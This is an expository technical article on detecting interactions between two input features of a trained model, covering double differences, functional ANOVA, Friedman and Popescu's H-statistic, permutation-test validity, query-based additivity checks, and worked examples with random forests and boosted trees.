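# Testing whether two input features interact in a trained model: permutation-based null distributions

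## What it means for a model to use two features jointly

Two input features of a model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, a model that predicts house prices from size and location may add the same amount for a big house everywhere, or it may add more in a good neighbourhood than in a bad one. Size and location interact only in the second case. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees learn interactions from their training data, and because those data are noisy, small interactions appear almost everywhere. A non-zero interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large interactions tend to be when no real one exists. A permutation test estimates this by randomly reordering part of the data and measuring the interaction again.

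A trained model's prediction function, f, takes the values of several features, x1, x2 and so on, and returns a number. It stays fixed once training is over. The training procedure built f from a sample of cases with a recorded outcome y, and a different sample would have led to a somewhat different f. The process that generated the cases has its own target function, the true average outcome at each input, which training can only approximate. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, write F for the model and F* for the target, and warn that even a highly accurate F can contain substantial interactions that F* lacks. The definitions below apply to any function of several features, including both the model and the target.

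### Additivity, interaction and the double difference

A main effect is the part of a function that depends on one feature alone. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives an example with four predicted house prices: 300,000 for a big house and 200,000 for a small one in a good location, and 250,000 and 150,000 in a bad location. Main effects fully explain these prices, because each equals 150,000, plus 100,000 if the house is big and 50,000 if the location is good. If the first price were 400,000 and the others stayed the same, this sum would be 100,000 too low for the big house in the good location. Any change to the main effects that corrected it would make at least one other price wrong.

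With more than two features the definition needs some care, because x1 and x2 may each combine with a third feature without combining with each other. A function is additive in x1 and x2 if one can write it as a sum of two functions, each of which leaves out one of the two:

f(x1, x2, z) = g(x1, z) + h(x2, z)

Here z stands for all the remaining features. An interaction between x1 and x2 is any departure from this form. The function x1x3 + x2x3, for example, is additive in x1 and x2, although each of them interacts with x3.

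Friedman and Popescu define interaction through slopes. Two numeric features interact in f if

E[(∂²f / ∂x1∂x2)²] > 0

The mixed derivative inside the brackets is the rate at which the slope of f along x1 changes as x2 moves. Squaring it keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, and the expectation averages over the distribution of the features. For categorical features, which have no slopes, Friedman and Popescu replace the derivative with finite differences. The simplest of these is the double difference. Take two values a and a' of the first feature and two values b and b' of the second, hold everything else fixed, and compute

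f(a,b) − f(a',b) − f(a,b') + f(a',b')

This is the effect of moving the first feature from a' to a when the second equals b, minus the effect of the same move when the second equals b'. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) interprets a general version of this difference as the marginal interaction among variables at a point when each increases by a given amount. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same quantity from game theory, as the contribution of two players who join together minus the contributions each makes when joining alone.

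If every double difference is zero, the split into two functions follows in one line. Choose reference values a' and b' and rearrange:

f(x1, x2, z) = f(a', x2, z) + [f(x1, b', z) − f(a', b', z)]

The first term does not depend on x1, and the bracket does not depend on x2. Conversely, any sum of this form has a double difference of zero, because each value of each piece appears twice with opposite signs. For a smooth f, the slope definition agrees, because integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle between (a',b') and (a,b) gives the double difference, so if the derivative is zero everywhere, every double difference is zero too.

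The derivative and finite-difference definitions of interaction can give different results for step functions. A decision tree predicts a constant within each cell of the input space, so its derivatives are zero wherever they exist, however strongly two features interact. The same is true of the rules from which Friedman and Popescu build their models. For such models, interaction has to be defined by finite differences, even when the features are numeric.

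Two small tables show the calculation, with each feature equal to −1 or 1. The first is for f = x1 + x2:

| | x2 = −1 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | −2 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 0 | 2 |

Raising x1 from −1 to 1 adds 2 in either column, and the double difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + (−2) = 0. The second table is for f = x1 + x2 + x1x2:

| | x2 = −1 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x1 = 1 | −1 | 3 |

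Raising x1 now adds 0 in the left column and 4 in the right. The double difference is 3 − (−1) − (−1) + (−1) = 4.

The main effects in a function's formula depend on how the features are coded. If each x is replaced with u = (x + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, the second function becomes 4u1u2 − 1. This formula has no separate terms for the two features, but the table and its double difference are unchanged. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with the logical functions AND and OR. Once the main effects are removed, both functions leave a multiple of the same checkerboard pattern, exclusive-or, but with opposite signs.

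Products such as x1x2 are the most familiar kind of interaction, but *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) counts any non-additive effect among any number of features as an interaction. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, a method for describing the shape of interactions, use a made-up model of power consumption in which a wave over the hours of the day appears only on weekdays. They then add the term sin(πx1x3), where x1 is the hour and x3 is the temperature. This term cannot be written as a function of the hour times a function of the temperature.

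### Correlation, curvature and importance

Correlation between two features is a property of the data's source, whereas interaction is a property of a function. People confuse them because both affect how well two features predict together. In an example from *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024), Y equals 4X1 + 2X2 exactly. One more unit of X2 adds 2 to Y whatever X1 is, so the double difference is zero everywhere and the features don't interact. Yet the two features predict more together than the sum of their separate predictive powers, because cases with a high X2 tend to have a low X1, which hides the benefit of X2 until X1 is known. Positive correlation would make the features partly redundant, so they would predict less together than that sum.

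A model can be nonlinear in one feature without that feature interacting with another. Heiß and colleagues use the example f = x1³ + x2 + 0.5x1x2, whose slope along x1 is 3x1² + 0.5x2. The 3x1² term bends the curve in the same way for every value of x2. The 0.5x2 term comes from the product term in f and makes the slope along x1 depend on x2, so the two features interact. Without the product term, the function would be x1³ + x2, which is strongly nonlinear but additive.

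Two features can both be important without interacting. In the first set of house prices, size and location both have large effects, but the prices are additive. Two features can also interact when neither affects the average prediction by itself. If f = x1x2 and each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average prediction is the same whichever value either feature takes, and all the variation in f comes from the interaction.

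Inspecting a model's parts is also an unreliable way to tell whether two features interact, because interaction depends on the function that the parts add up to. Friedman and Popescu point out that rules involving both features can combine so that the interaction shrinks or disappears. Suppose one rule adds 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and another adds 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Their sum is 1 whenever x1 = 1, so it does not depend on x2.

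### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The double difference concerns four inputs at a time. To describe a whole function, statisticians use the functional ANOVA decomposition, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, caution against confusing with classical analysis of variance, a test for differences between group means. It writes f as a sum of terms of rising order:

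f = g0 + Σ gj(xj) + Σ gjk(xj, xk) + … + g12…p(x1, …, xp)

The constant g0 is the average prediction. Each gj is the main effect of feature j, and each gjk is a pair term, the part of the joint effect of features j and k that their main effects don't capture. Higher-order terms involve three or more features. As Heiß and colleagues note, two features interact if and only if at least one term containing both is non-zero, so they can interact through a three-way term even if their pair term is zero.

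When the features are independent, one can compute each term by holding the chosen features at given values, averaging f over the others, and subtracting all the lower-order terms. In the second table above, with the four cells equally likely, this gives g0 = 0, g1 = x1, g2 = x2 and g12 = x1x2. Independence also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Here the variance of f is 3, and g1, g2 and g12 each contribute 1, so a third of the variation in the predictions comes from the interaction. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic is a share of this general kind.

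When the features are dependent, each term is orthogonal only to functions of smaller subsets of its own features, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The main effects g1 and g2 can then covary, so the variances of the terms need not add up to the variance of f. The terms also depend on how one averages over the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues show that averaging conditionally on the chosen features gives even a linear function a non-zero pair term. For example, suppose f = x1 + x2, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and their correlation is 0.5. The expected value of x2 given x1 is 0.5x1, and the same holds with the features swapped, so each main effect is 1.5 times its feature. The pair term must then be −0.5(x1 + x2) for the terms to sum to f, even though the double difference of f is zero. The generalised decomposition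 that Ferrere and colleagues study gives a pair term of zero here, because x1 and x2 already meet its conditions as main effects. Whether a non-zero pair term is evidence of interaction therefore depends on how the pair term is defined.

### Permutation tests

By the definitions so far, a single non-zero double difference proves that f has an interaction. A model trained on real data will almost always have one. Friedman and Popescu observe that sampling fluctuations can produce apparent interactions in the fitted model even when the target has none. We therefore need to know how large a double difference chance alone would produce, which we can estimate with a permutation test.

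Suppose five plants received fertiliser, five did not, and the fertilised ones grew taller on average. The test statistic is a number chosen in advance to summarise the evidence, here the mean height of the fertilised plants minus that of the unfertilised ones. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, that fertiliser has no effect on height and all ten heights come from one distribution. The null distribution is the distribution of values the statistic would take if the null hypothesis were true. We build it by keeping the heights fixed, repeatedly reassigning the ten labels at random, and recomputing the difference each time. There are 252 ways to assign five plants to each group. If the actual assignment gives the largest difference of all 252, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

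The test relies on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw changes what remains and the draws are therefore not independent. If fertiliser does nothing, the ten heights are exchangeable, and every assignment of the labels is equally likely given those heights, as *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) sets out for two groups in general. Ties aside, the observed statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the 252. It therefore lands in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time, even if the heights are not normally distributed or the sample is small.

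Listing every arrangement is rarely practical, so analysts draw some at random and compute

p = (1 + number of permuted values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of permutations)

Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, suggest thinking of the extra 1 as the unpermuted data, which is one of the possible arrangements. Leaving it out raises the type I error, the rate at which a test rejects a true null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate the increase for datasets simulated under the null hypothesis. With 20 simulated datasets and a threshold of 5 percent, the uncorrected fraction rejects a true null 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. The uncorrected fraction can also equal zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant under any correction for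 multiple tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. The corrected formula gives p-values that are slightly too large, which makes false rejections less likely. For two groups of five and 100 random permutations, none of them as extreme as the data, it gives 0.0099 where the exact value is 0.0080, because some of the random draws may repeat the original arrangement.

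The choice of reorderings can also invalidate the test, even when the data are exchangeable. Ramdas and colleagues take four independent draws from one distribution and use the sum of the first two as the statistic. They allow only the original arrangement and two others that swap the first pair with the second. Whenever the first pair has the larger sum, which happens half the time, the original arrangement has a larger statistic than both alternatives and the p-value is 1/3. A test at level 1/3 therefore rejects a true null half the time. This happens because applying the two swaps in succession produces an arrangement outside the set. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that random permutations keep the type I error at or below the stated level when they come from a set that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two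 members in succession. The set of all permutations meets both conditions. Ties in the data only make the test more conservative.

Power is the rate at which a test rejects a false null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth note that more permutations generally increase power, but it also depends on the choice of statistic. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates contrast the difference in means, which suits a suspected shift in the average, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can also detect a change in spread when the average stays the same. Both are valid because the guarantee on type I error holds for any statistic fixed before seeing the data.

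That guarantee holds only under exchangeability. Two groups with equal means but unequal spreads are not exchangeable, so a permutation test that compares their means may reject more often than its stated level.

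## Measuring how far a model departs from additivity

Testing whether two features interact requires a single number that measures their interaction. A double difference covers only four inputs, and its value depends on which four are chosen, so it is insufficient for this purpose. The most common summary is the H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu. It averages the model's predictions over all the other features, then measures how much of the remaining variation the sum of the two features' separate effects cannot explain.

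### Partial dependence

The partial dependence of f on chosen features is the average prediction at given values of those features, with the rest varying as they do in the data. For x1 and x2, with Z for all the other features, it is

PD12(a, b) = E[f(a, b, Z)]

The average runs over every case's Z, whatever values x1 and x2 have in that case. With n cases, the estimate is

PD12(a, b) = (1/n) Σ f(a, b, zi)

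where zi holds the other features of case i. The recipe in Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, is to copy the data, overwrite the chosen feature with a constant in every row, run the model on the altered rows and average its predictions. To find the partial dependence of house price on size at "big", for example, one relabels every house as big, leaves its location and everything else alone, and averages the predicted prices. Some altered rows may describe houses that hardly exist, and Herbinger and colleagues note that the H-statistic inherits this extrapolation problem.

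### The H-statistic

Suppose f is additive in x1 and x2, so that f = g(x1, z) + h(x2, z). Averaging over the other features gives

PD12(a, b) = E[g(a, Z)] + E[h(b, Z)]

The single-feature partial dependence PD1(a) equals the first term plus a constant, and PD2(b) equals the second term plus a constant. Centring all three functions, by subtracting from each its mean over the data, removes the constants and leaves PD12 = PD1 + PD2. The pairwise statistic measures how badly this equation fails:

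H²12 = Σ [PD12(xi1, xi2) − PD1(xi1) − PD2(xi2)]² / Σ PD12(xi1, xi2)²

Both sums run over the n cases, and H is the square root. To compute it:

1. For each case, estimate PD12 at that case's own values of the two features, and do the same for PD1 and PD2.
2. Subtract from each of the three resulting lists its own mean.
3. Subtract the PD1 and PD2 lists from the PD12 list, then square and add up what remains.
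4. Divide by the sum of squares of the PD12 list.

An H² of 0 means that the joint partial dependence is additive, and an H² of 1 typically means that both separate effects are flat. When the features are correlated, the separate effects and the interaction can partly cancel in PD12, which can push H² above 1. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) avoids this by computing PD12 on a grid of all combinations of values and weighting the cells as if the two features were independent.

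Friedman and Popescu also give a version for one feature against all the others. If xj interacts with nothing, the centred f equals PDj plus the partial dependence on all features except xj, written PD−j. The statistic is therefore

H²j = Σ [f(xi) − PDj(xij) − PD−j(xi,−j)]² / Σ f(xi)²

Its denominator is the same for every feature, so the scores are comparable across features. The documentation of *hstats*, a software package for these statistics, gives an example using a boosted-tree model of house prices in Miami. Interactions involving distance to the ocean account for about 6 percent of the variation in the predictions. The pairwise H² for ocean distance and the age of the house is about 8.5 percent, but this is a share of only those two features' joint effect, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6 percent.

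The pairwise statistic can miss an interaction that involves a third feature. Let f = x1 + x2 + x1x2x3, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The effect of x1 depends on x2 at every value of x3, but averaging over x3 removes the product, so PD12 = x1 + x2 and H²12 is 0. The one-against-all statistic for x1 includes the product and equals 1/3. Friedman and Popescu also define a three-way statistic, which measures what the single and pairwise effects do not explain.

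### The same function on different inputs

If f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, again with independent features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, then PD12 is f itself, because there are no other features to average over. PD1 and PD2 are the main effects, x1 and x2, which leaves a remainder of x1x2. H² is therefore the interaction's share of the variance of f, which is 1/3, as in the functional ANOVA decomposition.

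If the features are 0 or 1 instead, the same formula gives this:

| x1, x2 | f | f centred | PD1 + PD2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The squared remainder averages 1/16 and the squared centred f averages 19/16, so H² is 1/19.

A derivation in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski and Edelmann, 2024) explains the drop. For a function b1x1 + b2x2 + b12x1x2 with independent features, the partial dependence on x1 has slope b1 + b12m2, where m2 is the mean of x2. When m2 is 0, the product term adds nothing to the separate effects. If b1 and b12 are both 1, raising m2 to 1/2 raises the slope from 1 to 1.5, so the separate effects include part of the product term.

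Relabelling −1 as 0 would not change H², because the predictions would stay the same. A different mix of cases does change it, even for a fixed model. If each feature in the version coded −1 and 1 equals 1 in 90 percent of cases, H² falls from 1/3 to 1/19, although all four predictions and their double difference stay the same. One trained model can have a strong interaction by this measure in one population and a weak one in another.

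Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are x1 + x2, with each feature equal to 0 or 2. The log-odds are additive, but the predicted probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, with a double difference of about −0.28. For models with a yes-or-no outcome, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) computes H on the log-odds. An analyst who uses probabilities instead will find interactions that come only from the nonlinear conversion of log-odds to probabilities.

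### What the denominator does

The pairwise H² is a share of the pair's joint effect, so it can be large even when that effect is negligible. Let f = 10x3 + 0.01x1x2, with independent features equal to −1 or 1 as before. Averaging over x3 removes the first term, so PD12 = 0.01x1x2, while PD1 and PD2 are both zero. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, and H² is 1. But the interaction contributes only 0.0001 of f's total variance of 100.0001, or about one millionth.

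Friedman and Popescu fix this by replacing the denominator with Σ f(xi)², as in the one-against-all statistic. H² for the pair then becomes about 0.000001. They also keep the original version, because an interaction can be statistically significant without having much influence on the predictions, and an analyst may want to find it. Inglis and colleagues drop the denominator and report the root mean square of the remainder, which is in the units of the outcome and equals 0.01 in this example.

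The problem also appears in trained models. Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to a standard simulated dataset with ten features, in which only x1 and x2 interact and x6 to x10 have no effect on the outcome. The pairs (x8, x9) and (x7, x10) had the highest values of H, and the true pair did not stand out. Inglis and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 cases from the same simulation. H was high for the true pair, but also for many pairs of irrelevant features. Most of these false signals disappeared when they calculated H without the denominator.

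Gao and Sun prove when the denominator of H² reverses the ranking of two pairs. If D is the variance of a pair's interaction and M is the variance of its separate effects, then H² = D/(M + D). The pair with the smaller D gets the higher H² exactly when its ratio M/D is lower. In their example, the target is 10x1 + x1x2, and the trained model adds a small error, e·x3x4. The true pair, x1 and x2, has an H² of 1/101. The false pair, x3 and x4, has an H² of 1 for any nonzero e, so the ranking stays wrong even as the model converges to the target. In boosted-tree models trained on twelve simulated functions, 48 percent of the true pairs ranked in the top 15 with the denominator, compared with 88 percent without it.

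### Why trained models score above zero

When f is additive in two features, the estimated numerator is exactly zero, even if it is computed from only a few rows. The *hstats* documentation shows a total interaction of 0 for a linear regression without product terms. A positive score from a model trained on additive data therefore comes from interactions that f learned in training.

Suppose the target is x1 + x2 and the trained model is x1 + x2 + c·x1x2, where c varies from one training sample to the next and averages zero. If each feature is −1 or 1, H² is c²/(2 + c²). Positive and negative values of c both raise H², so its average across training samples is above zero even though the errors in the predictions average to zero.

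These accidental scores vary too much for a fixed threshold to work. If c is 0.1 in this example, H² is about 0.005. The same error gives an H² of 1/3 if the target is 0.1x1 + 0.1x2, and 1 if the target depends on neither feature. Since a real interaction can score 1/101, any threshold low enough to detect it would also count the last two errors as interactions. *Feature Interaction* and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) both note that there is no agreed value at which an H-statistic counts as strong.

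Without the denominator, c no longer depends on the separate effects, but it still varies with the sample size, the noise in the outcome and the flexibility of the model. Gao and Sun tried keeping every pair whose unnormalised strength in a single model exceeded 2 percent of the spread of the predictions. With 50 features (1,225 pairs), this rule kept about three false pairs in each run of boosted trees on additive data.

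Each score therefore needs a null distribution that reflects the pair in question as well as the sample size and the type of model.

### The cost of computing it

Computing the pairwise H² directly takes 3n² predictions, because each of its three partial dependence functions requires n predictions at each of n cases. The one-against-all statistic takes 2n² + n, for two such functions and the n ordinary predictions. (The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* swaps the leading terms, 3n² and 2n².) With 500 cases, one pair takes 750,000 predictions. All 1,225 pairs of 50 features take about 319 million if the pairs share the 50 single-feature functions. A null distribution from 100 retrained models takes 100 times as many predictions, plus the training.

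Most software therefore uses a subset of the rows. *hstats* uses 500 by default, and according to its documentation the estimates are typically not very robust. Inglis and colleagues used only 20 rows for a random forest with 17 features, and computing all the pairs still took 79 seconds on a laptop.

Small subsets make the score vary from run to run and can bias it upwards. In the example f = x1 + x2 + x1x2x3, the pairwise H² is 0 only because x3 averages zero. In a random subset of 30 rows, the average of x3 is typically about 0.18 away from zero, which leaves a term of 0.18x1x2 in PD12 and an H² of about 0.016. A permutation test can still be used if the observed and permuted scores are computed with the same subsampling rule, because the noise then affects both alike, though it lowers the test's power.

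Faster exact methods exist for ensembles of decision trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) processes the rows used for averaging and the points of interest in separate passes, so the running time grows with the sum of the two row counts rather than their product. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, report speeds up to five orders of magnitude faster than the scikit-learn library on a dataset of 400,000 rows.

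### Other statistics

A permutation test can use any statistic that is sensitive to interaction. Some statistics compare two variances or the losses of models trained without certain features, and others measure how much a feature's local effect varies between cases. Two more start from average predictions, as H does.

Greenwell and colleagues measure the importance of x1 at x2 = b by the standard deviation of PD12(a, b) as a varies. They take the standard deviation of these importances across all values of b, do the same with the features swapped, and average the two results. For f = x1 + x2 + x1x2 on −1 and 1, the importance of x1 is 0 when x2 = −1 and 2 when x2 = 1 (dividing by the number of values in each standard deviation), so the statistic is 1. In their boosted-tree simulation, the statistic ranked the true pair first. However, it can miss an interaction that reverses the direction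 of a feature's effect without changing its size. If f = x1x2, raising x1 from −1 to 1 changes the prediction by 2 when x2 = 1 and by −2 when x2 = −1. The importance of x1 is 1 in both cases, so the statistic is 0, even though f consists entirely of interaction and H² is 1.

Shapley interaction values describe individual predictions. They come from game theory, where a Shapley value divides a payout among players according to what each adds to the possible groups of other players. Write v(S) for the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the values they have in the case at hand and the others vary. *GPUTreeShap* (2020), a paper on fast computation for tree models, gives the interaction value of features i and j among M features as

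φij = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!)] × [v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither i nor j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is a double difference, in which each feature moves between "averaged over" and "known". The 2 in the denominator splits the effect equally between φij and φji, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) interprets these values using the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other feature goes from absent to present. This change equals φij + φji.

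For f = x1 + x2 + x1x2 at the point (1, 1), the only possible S is the empty set. The bracket is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so φ12 and φ21 are 1/2 each, and their sum equals the product term. At (1, −1) their sum is −1. The signed values average to zero over the four points, so a test statistic should average absolute values or squares. Unlike the pairwise H², these values also reflect a three-way term. For f = x1 + x2 + x1x2x3, the total for x1 and x2 is 1/2 or −1/2 at every input.

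In Gao and Sun's comparison on boosted trees, Shapley interaction values placed 87 percent of the true pairs in the top 15, about as many as the H-statistic without its denominator. However, according to *GPUTreeShap*, computing them takes much more time and memory than building the trees. Their sign is also hard to interpret, because a negative value can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, 2026).

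## Three hypotheses a test of interaction can address

All of these statistics put a number on the interaction in a trained model. An analyst can use such a number to test any of three null hypotheses:

- **The model is additive.** The function f, as training left it, has no interaction between the two features.
- **The score is ordinary for the training procedure.** The same procedure would often find this much interaction in data that contain none.
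- **The target function is additive.** In the process that generated the data, the average outcome has no interaction between the two features.

The same dataset can lead to different conclusions about the three hypotheses, which also call for different methods. The hypotheses about the training procedure and the target involve chance, because another sample would have produced another model. Additivity is a property of a deterministic f that anyone who can run the model can check.

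### Checking a fixed model with queries

Bogdanov and Wang (2020), in *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions*, describe the check. One draw works as follows:

1. Pick two values of the first feature, a and a', independently at random.
2. Pick two values of the second feature, b and b', in the same way.
3. Pick one random setting z of all the other features.
4. Run the model on the four combinations and compute the double difference.

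A single non-zero result refutes additivity, without a p-value or a null distribution.

The only complication is rounding. In single precision, a number format common in neural networks, neighbouring values near 300,000 are about 0.03 apart. If a model predicts house prices of that size, a double difference of 0.03 may be rounding error, but one of 50 is an interaction.

The check needs only 1,200 predictions for 300 draws, compared with 750,000 for the H-statistic of one pair with 500 cases. Because z stays fixed within each draw, the check also finds interactions that the pairwise H-statistic averages away, such as the one in f = x1 + x2 + x1x2x3. If the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, the double difference for this function is 4 or −4 in the quarter of draws where the two values of x1 differ and the two values of x2 differ.

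The same draws also measure the size of the interaction. Bogdanov and Wang prove that, if the draws are independent, the mean squared double difference is four times the mean squared gap between f and the closest additive function. In the example, the squared double difference is 16 in a quarter of draws and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 4. The closest additive function is x1 + x2, so the gap is x1x2x3, whose square is always 1.

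### What 300 draws without a violation establish

If every draw gives zero, f may still be non-additive at inputs that the draws missed. Suppose a share q of all possible draws would violate additivity. The chance that 300 independent draws contain no violation is (1 − q)^300, which is 0.049 for q = 1 percent and smaller for any larger q. So if all 300 draws give zero, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of possible draws violate additivity.

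For n draws the limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean draws lower it to 0.1 percent. Medical researchers apply the same rule to drug trials in which nobody had a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that observing no events does not show that a drug is harmless.

Limiting how often draws violate additivity also limits how often f differs from some additive function. If 99 percent of draws give zero, then for some fixed a' and b' the double difference is zero on at least 99 percent of inputs (a, b, z). On those inputs, f equals the additive function f(a', b, z) + f(a, b', z) − f(a', b', z). Bogdanov and Wang also prove a converse. If f differs from an additive function on a share δ of inputs, at most a share 4δ of draws can violate additivity, because each draw uses four inputs.

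These limits apply to how common violations are, but a rare violation can still be large. Suppose f = x1 + x2, plus 5 when both features are in their top 1 percent. The extra term applies to one input in 10,000 and affects about one draw in 2,550. A run of 300 draws would miss it 89 percent of the time, and finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 7,600 draws. An auditor who suspects such a special case should sample from the suspected region, since a non-zero double difference refutes additivity wherever it occurs.

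The limits also depend on how the inputs are drawn. Drawing each feature independently can produce houses with ten bedrooms and 30 square metres of floor space. If a model is additive for all realistic houses and non-additive only for impossible ones, the check will correctly detect an interaction that never affects a real prediction.

### Testing every pair at once

Theoretical computer scientists study such checks under the name of property testing, which aims to learn from a few queries whether a function has some property. In *New Direct Sum Tests*, Westover, Yu and Zheng (2024) set out the two requirements. The test must always accept a function that has the property (completeness), and it must reject, with at least a stated probability, a function that is far from having it (soundness). The double-difference check meets both requirements for additivity in one pair of features.

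A function that is additive in every pair of features is a sum of single-feature functions, which this literature calls a direct sum. Dinur and Golubev (2019), in *Direct Sum Testing*, gave a test that needs four queries per draw, for functions whose outputs are 0 or 1 and add modulo 2. Bogdanov and Prakriya, in *Direct Sum and Partitionability Testing over General Groups*, found a four-query test that also works for ordinary numbers. It draws two complete inputs, splits the features at random into two groups, and swaps the values of one group between the inputs. If f is a direct sum, the total of its outputs on the two inputs is the same before and after the swap. Bogdanov and Prakriya prove that the chance that the totals differ is at least a constant times the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest direct sum. The constant does not depend on the number of features.

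With 50 features, 1,200 predictions can thus screen all 1,225 pairs together. The screen does not show which pair caused a discrepancy, and it is less sensitive to any one pair. If the only interaction is x1x2, with each feature equal to −1 or 1, a discrepancy appears only when the two features land in different groups and both differ between the inputs. That happens in one draw in eight, compared with one in four when the check targets the pair directly.

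### Models with random output

Some models give different outputs for the same input, for example because they sample at random while predicting. Defining f as the expected output then makes sense, but a non-zero double difference no longer refutes additivity. If each output carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a double difference has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 100 outputs at each of the four inputs reduces this to 0.2. A double difference must exceed about 0.4 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and about 15 of 300 draws will do so even if f is additive.

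One way to combine the draws is to run the model twice on each draw's four inputs, compute a double difference from each run, and multiply the two. Their noise is independent, so the product's expected value is the square of the true double difference. The mean product over all draws therefore has an expected value of zero if f is additive, and above zero if violations have a non-zero chance of being drawn. An ordinary one-sided test of a mean can distinguish these two cases.

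Fixing the random seed makes the model deterministic again. The queries then test the function for that seed, which may have an interaction that disappears when the function is averaged across seeds.

### A non-additive forest from additive data

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 100 training cases at each of the four combinations. A fully grown tree gives each combination its own leaf and predicts the average outcome there. Each average is off by about 0.1, so the double difference, which combines four of them, is typically about 0.2 away from zero. Adding trees averages out the randomness from resampling but not the noise in the 400 original cases, so the forest's double difference is also typically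 about 0.2 away from zero.

With numeric features, split positions are another source of interaction. If a tree splits first on x1, an additive fit requires both branches to split on x2 at the same point and with the same effect. According to *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, this is extremely rare in finite samples, and even rarer in forests because they consider only a random subset of the features at each split. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, add that nearly fully grown trees overfit near their training points, which can create apparent interactions there.

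A tree predicts using only the cases in one leaf, so it cannot take advantage of x2 having the same effect everywhere. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, derive a limit on the accuracy of single trees that choose their splits on one sample and compute their averages on another. When the target is a sum of s smooth single-feature functions, the expected squared error of such a tree can fall no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of cases. This is the best possible rate for a smooth function of s features with no additive structure. Methods designed for additive targets can achieve n^(−2/3) in large samples. With ten features, halving the error at these rates takes 64 times as much data for the tree and about 3 times as much for the additive method.

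In the forest example, the model is not additive, although the target is. The hypothesis about the training procedure is also true, because forests trained on other samples from the same source would typically have double differences of about the same size. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce a double difference of 1, which is five times the standard deviation of 0.2 that it produces here. With real data, the analyst has to estimate this standard deviation, for example by retraining the model on artificial data without the interaction.

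### An additive model of a non-additive target

Boosting builds a model by adding up small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If every tree has only one split, each depends on a single feature, so their sum is additive whatever the training data contain.

Suppose we train such a model on y = x1x2, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The target's double difference is 4, but neither feature alone affects the average outcome. Apart from chance imbalances in the sample, no single split improves the predictions, so the model predicts about zero everywhere. *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* illustrates the same difficulty with a pattern in which no first split helps, although two successive splits would classify every case correctly.

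The query check would correctly show that this model is additive. Retraining on additive data would not reveal the target's interaction either, because one-split trees have an interaction score of zero on every dataset. The observed score would tie with every score in the null distribution, giving a p-value of 1. Failing to reject the hypothesis about the training procedure is evidence for an additive target only if the procedure could have learned the interaction.

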